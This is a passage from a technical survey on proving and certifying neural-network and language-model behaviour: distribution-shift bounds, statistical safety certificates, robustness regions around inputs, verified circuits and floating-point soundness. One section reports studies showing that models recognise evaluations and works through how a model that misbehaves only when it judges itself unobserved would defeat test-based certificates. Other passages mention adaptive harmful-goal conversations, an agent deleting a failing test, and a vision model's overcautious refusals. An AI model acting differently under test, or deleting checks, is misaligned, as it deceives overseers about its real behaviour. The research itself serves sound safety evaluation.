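A verifier can prove a bound on how far an autoencoder's output differs from the model's activity over a region, or prove that a feature stays above a threshold there. These proofs hold even if features vary with the training seed, because each proof is about one trained autoencoder with fixed weights. Absorption, too, can be checked exhaustively for first letters in a fixed prompt, since a program can go through every word in the vocabulary and determine the right answer.

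However, *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing*, a post about the Kantamneni study, warns that reconstruction error may be a poor guide to performance on practical tasks. An autoencoder could reproduce almost all of a model's activity and still divide it into features that don't match the concepts people care about.

A bound cannot show that a label names the right concept. If someone swapped the labels of the pathogen feature and a cooking feature, every theorem about the two features would still be true, because labels don't appear in the formulas. People could discover the swap only by testing the features on texts about pathogens and cooking. Finding a subtler error, such as a pathogen feature that is inactive on texts about anthrax, takes much more of the same kind of evidence.

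## When deployment inputs follow a different distribution

An average-case guarantee applies to one input distribution. If the inputs in deployment follow a different distribution, the theorem is still true, but its average is not the one that matters to users. How much of the guarantee carries over to deployment depends on how far apart the two distributions are.

### Two bounds on what survives

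Let P be the distribution in the theorem (called D in earlier sections) and Q the distribution of deployment inputs. The score s(x) lies between 0 and 1, and the theorem shows that its average under P is at least b.

One bound uses the total variation distance between P and Q, written TV. This is the largest difference between the probabilities that P and Q give to the same set of inputs. It is 0 if the distributions are identical and 1 if they have no inputs in common. Moving from P to Q lowers the average score by

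the sum over all inputs x of (P(x) − Q(x)) × s(x).

Only inputs that become rarer add to this loss. Since s is at most 1, the loss can't exceed the total probability that those inputs lose, which equals TV. So

average score under Q ≥ b − TV.

The other bound uses M, the largest factor by which any input becomes more common, so that Q(x) ≤ M × P(x) for every x. The error on an input is 1 − s(x), and its average under P is at most 1 − b. Each input counts at most M times as much under Q, so

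average error under Q ≤ M × (1 − b).

Suppose a classifier has a proved accuracy of 0.99 on messages of which 90% are in English and 10% in other languages. A company then uses it on a mix of 60% English and 40% other languages, with the same distribution of messages within each group. The total variation distance (TV) between the two mixes is 0.3, and the largest ratio of new to old probability (M) is 4. The TV bound therefore guarantees an accuracy of 0.69, and the M bound guarantees 0.96. The M bound can't be improved without more information, because the errors could all be in other languages. The classifier would then get 10% of those messages wrong, which is 4% of the new mix.

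The first bound does better when some deployment inputs are of a kind that never occurs under P. If 1% of inputs are like this and the rest keep their old proportions, M is infinite and the second bound is useless. But TV is only 0.01, so the first bound still guarantees 0.98.

If a proof covers each group separately, the guarantee weakens less when the mix of groups changes. If the theorem guaranteed 0.995 for English and 0.945 for other languages, the accuracy on the new mix would be at least 0.975. Calculating this bound requires knowing the new proportions, and the bound no longer applies if the messages within a group change too.

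### Lists of small numbers

These bounds can quickly become too weak to be useful, even for the small transformers that find the largest of four numbers. Suppose somebody uses one only on lists of numbers from 0 to 6, where its copying is unreliable. These lists make up (7/64)⁴, or about 0.014%, of the uniform distribution in the theorem. If Q is uniform over them, each is about 7,000 times as common as in the theorem's distribution, so M is about 7,000 and TV is about 0.99986.

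Even the brute-force accuracy of 0.9992 then guarantees nothing. The first bound is slightly below zero, and the second allows an average error of 7,000 × 0.0008 = 5.6, although the error can never exceed 1. To guarantee 99% accuracy on the 2,401 lists of small numbers, a theorem about the uniform average would have to allow at most 24 wrong answers in total, which means an accuracy of about 0.9999986.

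The theorem is consistent with the model failing on every list of small numbers, but it doesn't show that the model does. Unreliable copying is a reason to suspect failures, though the model may still get many of these lists right. Running it on all 2,401 lists would take less than a second and show which ones it gets wrong. Anyone who knows Q and can list its inputs can run the same check.

### Why nobody can write down Q for a language model

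A chatbot company's logs are a sample of past inputs, so they give good estimates of how often common kinds of message occur but poor estimates for rare kinds. If some kind of message never appears in a million randomly chosen ones, the company can conclude with 95% confidence only that it makes up less than about 3 in a million. A service that receives 100 million messages a day could still get about 300 of that kind daily. Logs also go out of date as people find new uses for the system.

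Some users choose inputs to cause a failure. An attacker who finds one failing input can send it repeatedly, making the error rate on the attacker's messages 100%, however rare the input is under P. High average accuracy may make such inputs harder to find, but it gives no protection once somebody has found one.

The system's behaviour also changes its inputs. In a conversation, each reply becomes part of the next input. *TRACE* (2026), which deals with safety over many turns, therefore averages the risk at each turn over the conversation histories that the model helps to produce. Retraining the model changes those histories, and so changes Q. A guarantee about opening messages doesn't cover later turns. Even if the chance of an unsafe reply is only 0.1% at each turn, the chance of at least one in 50 turns can be as high as 5%.

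For agents, the environment changes as well as the text. *State-Induced Risk Amplification of AI Agents* hypothesizes that an agent's actions can move its environment into risky states, which make further risky actions more likely. For example, a coding agent that deletes a failing test must then work without the warning the test would have given.

### Certificates over a chosen distribution of prompts

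Researchers have responded by choosing a distribution that they can write down and certifying models on that. *Lumos* (Chaudhary, Jain and colleagues, 2025) is a programming language for this purpose. A certificate takes three steps:

1. A program generates independent random prompts from the chosen distribution.
2. The model answers each one, and a judge marks the answer as acceptable or not.
3. A standard statistical formula, the Clopper–Pearson interval, converts the number of acceptable answers into a range for the true probability.

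At 95% confidence, the procedure produces a range that contains the true probability at least 95% of the time, so any particular range could be wrong. The procedure requires no access to the weights and works for models of any size.

Chaudhary and colleagues applied it to two models that answer questions about pictures, using scenes from a driving simulator. Each range below is a 95% confidence interval for the probability of a correct answer, computed from 200 scenes.

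| Question | Model | Clear weather | Hard rain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is a right turn possible? | Llava | 0.89–0.96 | 0.50–0.62 |
| Is a right turn possible? | Qwen2-VL | 0.78–0.88 | 0.03–0.10 |
| Is it necessary to stop? | Llava | 0.19–0.30 | 0.58–0.71 |
| Is it necessary to stop? | Qwen2-VL | 0.49–0.61 | 0.79–0.90 |

Changing only the weather reduced Qwen2-VL's accuracy on the right-turn question from 83% to 6%. The right answer was always yes, so these errors were overly cautious. In one case, the model advised against a clear turn because of poor visibility. Errors about stopping can be more dangerous. Llava once answered that the road was clear when there was a barrier across it. Both models were more accurate on the stopping question in the rain, perhaps because rain made them more inclined to advise stopping.

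Under the transfer bounds, certifying average accuracy over mixed weather would help little. If 95% of the scenes were clear and 5% rainy, Qwen2-VL would get about 79% of right turns correct. On a day of constant rain, M is 20, and the bound on the error would be 20 times 21%, which is far more than 100% and so guarantees nothing. The model's actual accuracy on such a day would be 6%.

Raising the confidence level does not solve this problem, because it only guards against bad luck in drawing the sample. When Wadhwa and colleagues raised the confidence of their certificates from 95% to 99%, the lower bounds fell by only one or two percentage points. Each certificate is based on 300 prompts, with adversarial instructions drawn from a prepared collection. They also found, with 95% confidence, that for every model at least 27% of the prompts in a programming task had more than a 10% chance of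 producing insecure code. For Llama 3.3 70B, the figure was at least 46%. The certificates do not cover other requests or attacks unlike those in the collection.

In *How Catastrophic Is Your LLM?*, Wang, Chaudhary and colleagues (2025) certified whole conversations. They collected questions related to harmful goals, such as making a toxin, and linked those with similar meanings. One distribution of conversations follows random paths through these links. Another adapts to the model, so the next question is more likely to be closer to the harmful goal if the model answers and further away if it refuses. Two models can therefore face different questions under the same rule. On one distribution, the worst model's certified probability of a catastrophic response was at least 70%. The certificates don't cover questions outside the collection or attackers who use other strategies.

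*Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models* (Nazeri, Schmuck and colleagues, 2026) bounds the probability of harmful output for a single given prompt, so the result doesn't cover any other prompt. *Risk-certified prompt optimization for LLM-as-a-judge guardrails* (2026) certifies a judge that screens for malicious inputs. The certificate corrects for the way a judge's instructions look better than they are when developers pick them as the best of many versions. It still assumes that the examples used for certification are independent draws from the distribution of interest. *Noisy but Valid* (2026) states that its certificates are relative to the human-labelled data used to calibrate them, and warns against relying on them in high-stakes settings without other safeguards.

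A proof that a model is unsafe carries over to new conditions better than a proof that it is safe. If a model provably fails on at least 27% of some distribution, then failing prompts exist, and an attacker can use them regardless of what ordinary users send. But a proof that a model succeeds on 99.9% of that distribution shows nothing about prompts outside it. Most of the striking results so far are proofs of failure.

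The best available step is to recompute a safety certificate on inputs closer to those the system will receive. Wadhwa and colleagues suggest that anyone who adopts an open model do this for the prompts they expect to serve. Their own check of 300 prompts took under 25 minutes, so recomputing is quick, but it doesn't help with inputs that nobody expected.

### Models that recognise evaluations

Developers usually collect evidence about a model from tests, and language models can often tell tests from real use. For *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) gathered 413 transcripts of evaluations and 333 of real use. They asked 12 models up to five questions about each transcript, such as whether it came from a benchmark or a live system, and scored the transcript by the share of answers that pointed to an evaluation.

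The AUROC here is the chance that a random evaluation gets a higher score than a random piece of real use, so guessing would give 0.5. It ranged from 0.76 for Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Haiku 4.5 to 0.89 for Claude Opus 4.6. Within each of the Anthropic, OpenAI and Google families, the newest model had the highest AUROC.

Models can represent the difference between evaluation and deployment without being asked about it directly. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) trained linear probes on the internal activity of six models. In every model, a probe separated evaluation prompts from deployment prompts with an AUROC above 0.7. Li and colleagues also cite Anthropic's report that Claude Sonnet 4.5's explicit remarks about being evaluated rose from 20% to 80% during training.

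These measurements put a lower limit on how far apart tests and real use are. A detector's hit rate can't exceed its false-alarm rate by more than TV. It follows that if a detector has an AUROC of A,

TV ≥ 1 − √(2 × (1 − A)).

An AUROC of 0.89 implies a TV of at least about 0.53. By the first transfer bound, a proved average of 0.99 on the evaluation transcripts would guarantee at most 0.46 on the deployment transcripts. Part of this distance comes from ordinary differences in content, since the evaluations in the collection were mostly short questions and the real use included more coding, but any difference between the distributions weakens the bound, whatever its cause. The deployment transcripts also came from public sources and are unlikely to match any one company's traffic.

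Test results can also mislead if the model behaves differently when it detects a test. Suppose it misbehaves on 1% of the inputs it classifies as real use and never on those it classifies as tests. If it classifies 2% of test inputs and 80% of real inputs as real use, it misbehaves on 0.02% of test inputs and 0.8% of real inputs, a rate 40 times higher in deployment. A certificate based on the tests could therefore be correct about the test inputs but greatly understate the rate of misbehavior in deployment.

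The transfer bounds already allow for a model that behaves differently when it recognises a test, since they assume that failures occur wherever they would worsen the average most. For such a model, the bound may be close to the truth, because the failures fall where real inputs differ from test inputs. People often set these bounds aside as too pessimistic because, in other models, that overlap would be an unlucky coincidence.

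Li and colleagues measured whether models can recognise an evaluation when asked, not whether they do so unprompted or act on it. They regard their scores as an upper limit on what models would notice unprompted, provided the models answered honestly. They also cite some evidence that awareness of being evaluated affects behaviour. In several experiments, strengthening or removing the internal directions linked to this awareness changed models' behaviour in ways relevant to safety.

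One remedy is to build tests from real conversations. Williams and colleagues at OpenAI proposed removing the last reply and having the model under test write a new one. This makes the test inputs much more like deployment inputs, but the rest of the conversation still contains another model's writing. When Li and colleagues replaced up to nine of the final messages in this way, the identity of the original model still accounted for 8% to 11% of the variation in scores.

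### What worst-case guarantees avoid, and their price

A worst-case guarantee mentions no distribution. If the property holds for every input in a domain X, it holds however often each of those inputs occurs, and it doesn't matter who chose them or whether the model recognises a test. Failures are possible only outside X, so for any deployment distribution Q,

probability that the property holds ≥ Q(X),

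where Q(X) is the share of deployment inputs that lie in X. Nobody has to write down Q to use this. It is enough to know how often inputs fall outside X, and where a program can check whether an input is in X, the system can reject those that aren't. For the transformers that find the largest number, a saved set of the lists that passed the cubic proof's check would serve as X.

A single failure makes a worst-case guarantee false. Wang and colleagues hold that, in a large enough space of conversations, every language model has some conversation that leads to catastrophic output. If so, a worst-case guarantee over all conversations is false, and no verifier can prove it. They chose to measure probabilities for this reason. Chaudhary and colleagues add that verifiers that analyse a network's weights don't scale to current language models and lose too much precision on them. They conclude that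 statistical certificates are the strongest guarantees attainable in practice.

Worst-case bounds also become loose over long interactions. *Certified Multi-Turn Robustness for LLM Safety via Compositional Bounds and Safety Persistence* (2026) starts from the probability p that the next turn is safe when the conversation is in its worst possible state. The simplest lower bound on the probability that all k turns are safe is then pᵏ. With p = 0.99, this bound is only 0.61 for 50 turns, even if nearly all states are much safer than the worst one. The paper gets tighter bounds by grouping conversations with similar content, then bounding the risk within each group and in moving between groups.

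Researchers usually make a worst-case statement both true and provable by shrinking X, the set of inputs it covers, often to small regions around inputs they already have. This lowers Q(X), the share of deployment inputs that fall in X. If Q(X) is 1%, the theorem guarantees nothing about the other 99% of deployment inputs.

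## Proofs that cover small regions around known inputs

When a worst-case guarantee covers only small regions around known inputs, its value in deployment depends on how many other real inputs lie inside those regions. The region around an image contains a great many other images, though they all look nearly the same, while the region around a sentence may contain no other real sentences.

### The ball around an image

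The usual region is the ball of radius ε. Around an input c with coordinates c₁ to cₙ, it contains every x for which

|xᵢ − cᵢ| ≤ ε for every i.

With distance measured this way, the ball is a cube with sides of length 2ε. If c is a photograph with pixel values from 0 to 1, and ε is 0.01, the ball contains every picture that differs from c by at most 0.01 in each pixel. All of these are possible inputs, because any list of pixel values makes a picture. The ball includes versions of c altered by slight camera noise or by an attacker's invisible changes.

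A second photograph of the same scene, taken from a step to the left, lies far outside the ball of radius ε around the first. In experiments by Geng and colleagues, robustness proofs around the training images of a digit covered none of the test images. A larger ε would cover more, but Tramèr and colleagues showed that a large enough ball also contains images whose correct label is different.

### Circuits that match the model throughout a region

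Hadad and colleagues use such balls to find circuits that keep matching the full network when an image changes slightly. They call a circuit input-robust if

‖circuit(z) − network(z)‖ ≤ δ for every z in the balls around a given set of images,

with everything outside the circuit held at constant values.

This statement compares two functions, but verifiers take one network. The researchers therefore combine a copy of the circuit and the full network into a single network that feeds the same input to both. The verifier can then determine in one query whether their outputs can differ by more than δ. Sharing the input makes the proof easier because the verifier can account for how the two sets of outputs rise and fall together, which it would miss if it bounded each set separately.

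Using constant values outside the circuit is a weakness, because the network might never produce them. A second property, patching robustness, requires the circuit to match the network on the given images when the other components take any values that some input in the region could produce. The joined network for this query takes a known image, which goes to the circuit, and any input from the region, which goes to the full network. The full network then supplies the values for the components outside the circuit.

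To find a circuit, the method starts with the full network and tries removing one component at a time. It keeps a removal only if the verifier proves that the remaining circuit still matches the network. For comparison, Hadad and colleagues ran the same search but tested each removal only on sampled inputs, then checked whether the resulting circuits matched the network over the whole region.

| Images | Sampling-based circuits that matched throughout | Average size, sampling | Average size, proof | Average time for a proved circuit |
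|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 (everyday objects) | 46.5% | 16.5 | 19.2 | 50 minutes |
| MNIST (digits) | 19.2% | 12.6 | 15.8 | 10 minutes |
| GTSRB (traffic signs) | 27.6% | 28.9 | 29.6 | 17 minutes |
| TaxiNet (views from a taxiing aircraft) | 9.5% | 5.8 | 6.8 | 3 minutes |

All the circuits found with proofs matched throughout, because the search removes a component only when the removal is proved safe. They had only about one to three more components on average than the circuits found by sampling, so sampling came close to the right size but usually left out something that mattered. Sampling took less than a second. Results for patching were similar, with between 33% and 63% of the circuits found by setting everything outside them to zero or average values still matching when those values could vary.

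Proving both properties at once can also make the search more reliable. Adding a component to a circuit sometimes spoils the match, for instance when the new component needs another one to cancel its effect. Hadad and colleagues prove that this can't happen under three conditions: the circuit has both properties, the region for patching includes the region for inputs, and any mixture of reachable values is itself reachable. The search then ends with a circuit from which nothing more can be removed. The last condition is hard to meet, because a mixture of values from two images may be one that no single image produces.

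All of these experiments used small image classifiers, and the theorems cover only images very close to the chosen ones.

### The ball around a sentence

A transformer turns each token into a list of numbers called an embedding, and proofs about text usually place the ball in the space of these embeddings. Most points in this space correspond to no text, such as the point a tenth of the way from "cat" to "dog". GPT-2 small has 50,257 tokens, so at each position in a sentence, only 50,257 points in its 768-dimensional space are the embedding of a token.

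Zhang and colleagues, who certified attention heads over such balls, measured how far apart the tokens are in BERT-tiny, a language model with 4.4 million parameters. For each of its 30,522 tokens, they found the distance to the nearest other token, measured by the coordinate that differs most. The smallest of these distances was 0.030 and the median was 0.106. Typical radii in their experiments, 0.001 and 0.002, are about 3% and 7% of the smallest distance.

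Changing one token therefore moves some coordinate by at least 0.030, which is 15 times the larger radius. By this measure, the ball around a sentence contains no other sentence of the same length. Longer and shorter sentences are also outside it, because they have a different number of coordinates. For someone who can only send text, the theorem covers a single input, and running the model once on that input would establish the same thing.

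Zhang and colleagues say that their certificates are meant for continuous changes to the embeddings, not changes of wording. Someone with a model's weights can change the embeddings directly in this way, but a person typing into a chatbot can't. The measurements cover only BERT-tiny. Whether GPT-2's tokens are equally far apart is easy to check by comparing their embeddings with each other.

### What the certificates for GPT-2 show

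The main property in this work is that one token gets more of a head's attention than any other throughout the ball. The proof first bounds each token's share of the attention, then uses the fact that the shares add up to 1. Suppose three tokens have shares between 0.5 and 0.7, between 0.3 and 0.5, and between 0.2 and 0.4. The three lowest values add up to 1, so the shares must be exactly 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, and the first token gets the most attention. Without the sum, the ranges would allow the first two tokens to tie at 0.5.

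The two GPT-2 heads that earlier research labelled as detectors of repeated names differ sharply on this test, but the result depends on the radius. The table also includes a third head without that label.

| Head | Expected pattern on the original prompts | Certified at ε = 0.0005 | ε = 0.001 | ε = 0.002 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 (labelled) | 60 of 60 | 100% | 95% | 0% |
| 0.1 (labelled) | 36 of 60 | 1.7% | 0% | 0% |
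| 0.6 | 31 of 60 | 47% | 7% | 0% |

When the radius doubles from 0.001 to 0.002, head 0.10's success rate drops from almost 100% to zero. If GPT-2's tokens are spaced like BERT-tiny's, none of these balls contains a second prompt, so the table doesn't show how any of the heads would respond to a reworded sentence. The table is more useful as a measure of how large a disturbance the pattern is sure to survive.

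These heads are in the first layer, where Zhang and colleagues calculate every bound from the weights. For deeper layers and for the model's final output, they use a linear approximation of the earlier computation, with an allowance for its error. To set the allowance, they estimate the error from at most a few dozen random points and multiply the estimate by a safety factor. A rigorous bound on the error exists, but on a small test network it was at least 75 times larger than the allowance they used.

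A sample can miss the largest error in a region. Earlier drafts of the paper used a safety factor of 1.5 for GPT-2's output, and two of the certificates were false because an attack within the certified radius changed the model's next token. The researchers raised the factor to 2, and attacks then exposed no false certificates in 450 tests on GPT-2 and BERT-tiny. The paper describes all its certificates as sound, but a certificate that relies on a sampled error allowance isn't a sound proof. With the larger factor, the method certified GPT-2's next token for 98% of test inputs at a radius of 0.0005 and for 40% at 0.002.

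### Regions built from synonyms

When the input is text, the domain of a proof should contain other texts. One way to do this is to list acceptable substitutes for each word and require the network to give the same answer for every combination of them. *Automatic Perturbation Analysis for Scalable Certified Robustness and Beyond* (2020), for example, takes up to eight substitutes per word from an embedding space in which synonyms are generally close together and antonyms far apart.

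A 20-word sentence with eight substitutes for each word has 9²⁰ versions (about 12 billion billion), far too many to run one by one.

Verifiers therefore enclose the versions in a simpler shape. Suppose embeddings had only two numbers, with "good" at (1, 4), "great" at (3, 5) and "fine" at (2, 1). The easiest shape is a box that runs from 1 to 3 in the first coordinate and from 1 to 5 in the second. *Introduction to Neural Network Verification* (2021) explains that such a box contains every substitution "and more", but is easy to construct because each word's range depends only on that word's list of substitutes. In this example, the box also contains (3, 1), which doesn't correspond to any word.

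A tighter shape is the convex hull, the smallest region that contains the points and every straight line between them. In the example it is a triangle, which leaves out (3, 1) but still consists almost entirely of points that aren't words. It could also contain the wrong word, if "awful" were at (2, 3). Huang, Stanforth and colleagues (2019), in *Achieving Verified Robustness to Symbol Substitutions via Interval Bound Propagation*, used such regions for synonyms and changed characters. They also had to change how they trained their text classifiers to make them easier to verify.

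A proof that covers points no text can reach is harder, because the network may fail at those points, and the extra coverage protects no user. *SAFER: A Structure-free Approach for Certified Robustness to Adversarial Word Substitutions* (Ye, Gong and Liu, 2020) avoids such points by working with actual words. Its classifier takes a vote over many random word substitutions, and statistics bound how far any allowed substitution could shift the vote. The method works for larger models because it only requires running them, but its guarantee has a small chance of being wrong.

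None of these domains includes most ways of rewording a sentence. Replacing words one at a time can turn "Are you a robot?" into "Are you a machine?" but never into "Am I speaking with a person?" *S-GBT* (2026) still defines its domain by word-for-word substitution. A fixed list of prompts, like the 1,280 in Somani's proof, is also narrow, but anyone can read it and see what the theorem covers.

### Which sentences a proved region contains

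Casadio, Dinkar and colleagues (2024), in *NLP Verification*, measured how well verified regions match the sentences they are supposed to contain. They built two filters that could screen messages to a chatbot. One recognises questions about whether the user is talking to a machine, and the other medical questions. In each filter, a language model turns the whole sentence into a single point, and a small classifier labels that point. The proofs cover only the classifier.

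The researchers drew a region around each relevant training sentence and used a verifier to try to prove that every point in it gets the right label. They then generated variants of the same sentences, with changes such as typing errors, missing words and, for medical questions, machine-written paraphrases. They counted how many of these variants fell inside any of the regions.

| Type of region | Machine questions: regions proved | Machine questions: rewordings inside | Medical questions: regions proved | Medical questions: rewordings inside |
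|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cube, ε = 0.005 | 88.7% | 1.95% | 97.9% | 0.09% |
| Cube, ε = 0.05 | 0% | 38.5% | 5.0% | 28.5% |
| Box around several rewordings | 1.8% | 47.7% | 50.1% | 28.7% |

The verifier proved a large share of the smallest cubes, but for medical questions those cubes contained only 10 of 11,209 rewordings. Larger cubes contain many more rewordings, but the verifier could prove hardly any of those cubes. It did better with boxes drawn around actual rewordings, especially for medical questions, where it proved ten times as many boxes as larger cubes.

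The table counts rewordings in all regions, whether proved or not. In a later experiment, Casadio and colleagues used stronger paraphrases, a more precise verifier and classifiers trained to be stable within the boxes, and counted only rewordings in proved regions. At best, these regions contained 21.7% of rewordings for machine questions and 70.6% for medical ones. These figures may still overstate coverage in real use, because the rewordings came from the same methods and sentences used to build the boxes.

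Regions can also contain sentences that don't belong there. "You a chump", a rewording of "Are you a chump?", fell inside a region where the filter was proved to classify every input as a question about being a machine, so the proof guarantees that the filter gets this sentence wrong. At most three of the 3,400 regions for machine questions contained a known sentence of the wrong kind, and none of the medical regions did.

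A paraphrase may also change the meaning before anyone draws a region around it. For example, the model that wrote the paraphrases turned "Where did my period go??" into "I seem to have misplaced my period". Two people checked 50 of its paraphrases of chatbot questions. One judged that 20% no longer had the right label and the other judged that 24% didn't, though they often disagreed about which ones.

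A stray sentence does the most harm in a region that the filter is supposed to let through, because a dangerous request could then be proved to pass. Casadio and colleagues therefore verify only the regions for questions that the filter should catch. They also suggest using the regions while the system runs. A program can convert each incoming question to a point and check whether it lies in a proved region, so operators can measure how much of their traffic the theorem covers.

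Attention heads that look stable in a tiny ball can look much less stable over paraphrases. Zhang and colleagues built regions from sets of five paraphrases with the same number of tokens. These regions were up to 3,500 times as wide as the ball. Two heads in BERT-tiny had passed every test in the ball, but over the wider regions the top token was certain in only 43% to 57% of cases for one head and 0% to 57% for the other, depending on the set. Some of the loss may come from meaningless points in the regions. The boxes that Ladner and Althoff used to measure how features overlap under paraphrase have the same problem.

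### Stable and wrong

A robustness proof shows that a network gives the same answer throughout a region around an input, whether or not that answer is correct. A filter that labels every request "safe" is therefore perfectly robust in a region of any size. Similarly, if a network misreads a traffic sign, a circuit proved to match the network around that input will misread the sign in the same way.

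Researchers can rule out some of these cases by counting an input only if the network's original answer is correct as well as provably stable. Ye and colleagues report 87.35% for film reviews on this measure, called certified accuracy. It requires a correct label for each starting input and assumes that the label stays correct throughout the region. That assumption is reasonable for most synonyms in a film review, but much less safe for instructions about medicine, where changing "two" to "ten" leaves almost the whole sentence intact. Casadio and colleagues left negation out of their medical rewordings because "pain when straightening knee" and "no pain when straightening knee" call for different answers.

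Some properties address the opposite failure, in which a network ignores a change that ought to matter. Casadio and colleagues describe work by Welbl and colleagues, who verified that deleting words from a model's input doesn't make it more confident. A safety case could use both kinds of property, but someone still has to decide which changes should alter the answer.

Stability can also be a misleading guide to which parts of a network matter. Zhang and colleagues trained a tiny transformer with two attention heads to find a marked token. One head had a very stable attention pattern, and attacks changed its top token in 5.0% of positions, compared with 18.3% for the other head. Yet removing the stable head left accuracy under attack at 100%, while removing the other lowered it to 90% at the two larger radii. The task requires attention that follows the marked token, and the stable head contributed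 little, so choosing heads by their certificates alone would have favored the less useful head.

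## The model that was proved and the model that runs

A theorem can cover the right inputs and still be about a different function from the one people use. Researchers sometimes rebuild a model to make a proof possible. Most proofs also treat numbers as exact, whereas computers round them. Developers often convert, compress or retrain a model after verification.

### Building a circuit that a solver can handle

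Somani's theorem about closing quotation marks applies to a rebuilt model. In the first version of the paper, from May 2026, direct verification worked only for circuits from a model with about 8,000 parameters. The July revision reaches the size of GPT-2 by changing the model until the proof becomes simple.

One obstacle was normalisation, in which a transformer repeatedly rescales its internal activity by an amount that depends on the input. Somani trained the model further while gradually replacing all 25 normalisation steps with fixed scaling. This raised the model's loss (its average prediction error) on web text by only 0.0087, to 3.2056.

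The other obstacle was attention, which multiplies quantities that all depend on the input. In selected heads, Somani replaced this calculation with a short program that sets where the head attends, using only the tokens and their positions. Such a program could express a rule like "attend to the opening quotation mark". Somani then adjusted only the weights of those heads. The final circuit has three connections, running from the input tokens through one ordinary layer and one program-controlled head to the scores for the two quotation marks.

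Somani proved four properties of this circuit on the 1,280 listed prompts:

| Property | What it requires |
|---|---|
| Equivalence | The circuit chooses the same mark as the reference program on every prompt. |
| Invariance | Changing parts of the prompt that shouldn't matter never changes the choice. |
| Necessity | Removing any one connection changes the choice on at least one prompt. |
| Robustness | The choice stays the same if each number in the circuit's final activity moves by up to 0.01. |

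The whole verification took 67 seconds. Somani points out that running the prompts is enough to establish equivalence. Robustness requires more than that, because it covers a continuous region around each prompt's final activity.

### Why Somani stopped looking for an existing circuit

Somani first tried to find an exact circuit in the unmodified model by selecting circuits on one set of prompts and testing them on fresh ones. A circuit for closing brackets was exact on the prompts used to find it but got only 247 of 256 fresh prompts right. A second attempt, with more prompts for selection, got 255 of 256. On the third attempt, the bracket circuit got all 512 fresh prompts right, but only by keeping all 144 of the model's attention heads. The circuit for quotation marks, which had passed both earlier tests, got 511 of 512 on the third.

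Somani then combined the third attempt's 768 selection prompts and 512 test prompts into a domain of 1,280 prompts. No fresh prompts remained to test the new circuit, so the theorem is no evidence about prompts outside the domain. A solver also found a short artificial input on which the claim fails. Somani published this counterexample and left it out of the domain.

The original model also had a backup route to the right answer. When Somani removed the two selected attention heads, before installing any programs, the model still chose the right mark on 1,256 of the 1,280 prompts. Removing the whole selected circuit reduced that to 710, not much better than guessing, so the backup route probably shares some of the circuit's other parts. The rebuilt model still has this route. Each connection is necessary within the three-connection circuit, but the full model can usually choose the right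 mark without the program-controlled head.

For quotation marks, a second route to the right answer does no harm. But even if a theorem showed that a circuit never triggers a forbidden action, another route through the model might still trigger it.

Somani lists several things that the paper does not claim:

- that the original attention heads carry out the program
- that the unmodified model contains a three-connection circuit
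- that the circuit is right outside the 1,280 prompts
- that the bracket task is verified at this scale
- that the result covers the full vocabulary, rather than only the two marks
- that the language model as a whole is verified

The theorem applies to a deployed system only if someone deploys the rebuilt model, and even then it covers only part of that system. The rebuilt model also predicts slightly worse than the original, because installing and adjusting the program raised perplexity, a measure of prediction error, from 24.67 to 25.57.

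### Rounding and the order of operations

Somani's proof uses exact fractions, but the model runs on rounded numbers. Somani merged the fixed scaling steps into neighbouring layers, which left the model algebraically unchanged. In a 16-bit format, the old and new versions still seemed to disagree substantially because they rounded differently. At higher precision, their scores differed by less than 0.0001.

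Computers usually store such numbers in floating point, which keeps a fixed number of binary digits. The double-precision format keeps 53, so just above 2⁵³ it can represent only even whole numbers. Szász and colleagues use this to show that the order of a sum matters. The exact value of 2⁵³ + 1 − 2⁵³ is 1, but a computer can get two answers:

- Adding first: 2⁵³ + 1 has no exact representation and rounds to 2⁵³. Subtracting 2⁵³ then gives 0.
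- Subtracting first: 2⁵³ − 2⁵³ is 0, and adding 1 gives 1.

Every neuron computes a sum, often with thousands of terms, and the hardware and software determine the order in which the terms are added. Cooper, Jeong and colleagues (2026), in *Accelerating the Mitigation of LLM Inference Nondeterminism Across GPU Architectures*, explain that different GPUs, the chips that run most language models, divide up the same sum in different ways. If two tokens have nearly equal scores, the resulting differences in rounding can change which one scores higher. The rest of the response then continues from a different token.

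These differences can be large enough to affect test results. *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025) ran models under 12 combinations of GPU type, number of GPUs and number of requests processed together. The models always chose the most likely token, so there was no deliberate randomness. One reasoning model's accuracy on a mathematics competition still varied with a standard deviation of up to 9% in a 16-bit format, but it hardly varied with 32-bit numbers.

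### Theoretical and practical soundness

Szász and colleagues therefore distinguish two statements that a verifier might try to prove. Let f be the exact network, and let R(x) be the set of all outputs that the deployed program could give for the input x. R(x) can contain several outputs because the order of operations may change from one run to the next. The statements are

theoretical: for every x in X, P holds of f(x)

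practical: for every x in X, P holds of every output in R(x).

A theoretically sound verifier is sound for the exact network, and a practically sound one is sound for the deployed program.

Suppose a network only adds the three numbers above, and the property to prove is that its output is at least 1. A verifier that subtracts first gets exactly 1 and proves the property, which is true of the exact network. But a program that adds first returns 0. Exact arithmetic in the proof wouldn't help, because the theorem would still be about f. If the verifier instead adds first and rounds its bounds outwards, it gets a range from 0 to 2, which includes both possible outputs.

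Szász and colleagues prove that interval arithmetic is practically sound if the program always performs its operations in the same order and the verifier uses that order with the same precision and rounding rules. They show that this guarantee fails when the order is unknown or varies. None of the verifiers they tested was practically sound. Current verifiers can therefore miss behaviour that depends on the computing environment.

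Rounding can also break a property of an ordinary network component. Manino, Farias and colleagues (2025), in *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level*, give the example of SoftSign, the function x / (|x| + 1). In exact arithmetic, SoftSign never decreases as x increases, but in 32-bit arithmetic it falls from 0.9375 when x is 15 to 0.93749994 when x is about 15.000003.

An error this small usually has no practical effect. In *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution*, Murray (2026) searched three normally trained image classifiers for cases where rounding made a robustness certificate false. Murray found them only for image changes of about 0.000002 or less, far below the standard limits of 0.141 to 0.3 for these classifiers. At the standard limits, a search around the certified test images found no false certificates. The gap is tiny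 for these models, but a certifier that assumes exact arithmetic cannot show this.

### Certifying the rounded computation

Murray's remedy is to require a larger margin. An exact-arithmetic certificate of this type requires the winning class to lead every other by more than L × ε, where ε limits the change in the input and L limits how fast the lead can shrink as the input changes. Murray's certificate requires

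lead > L × ε + E,

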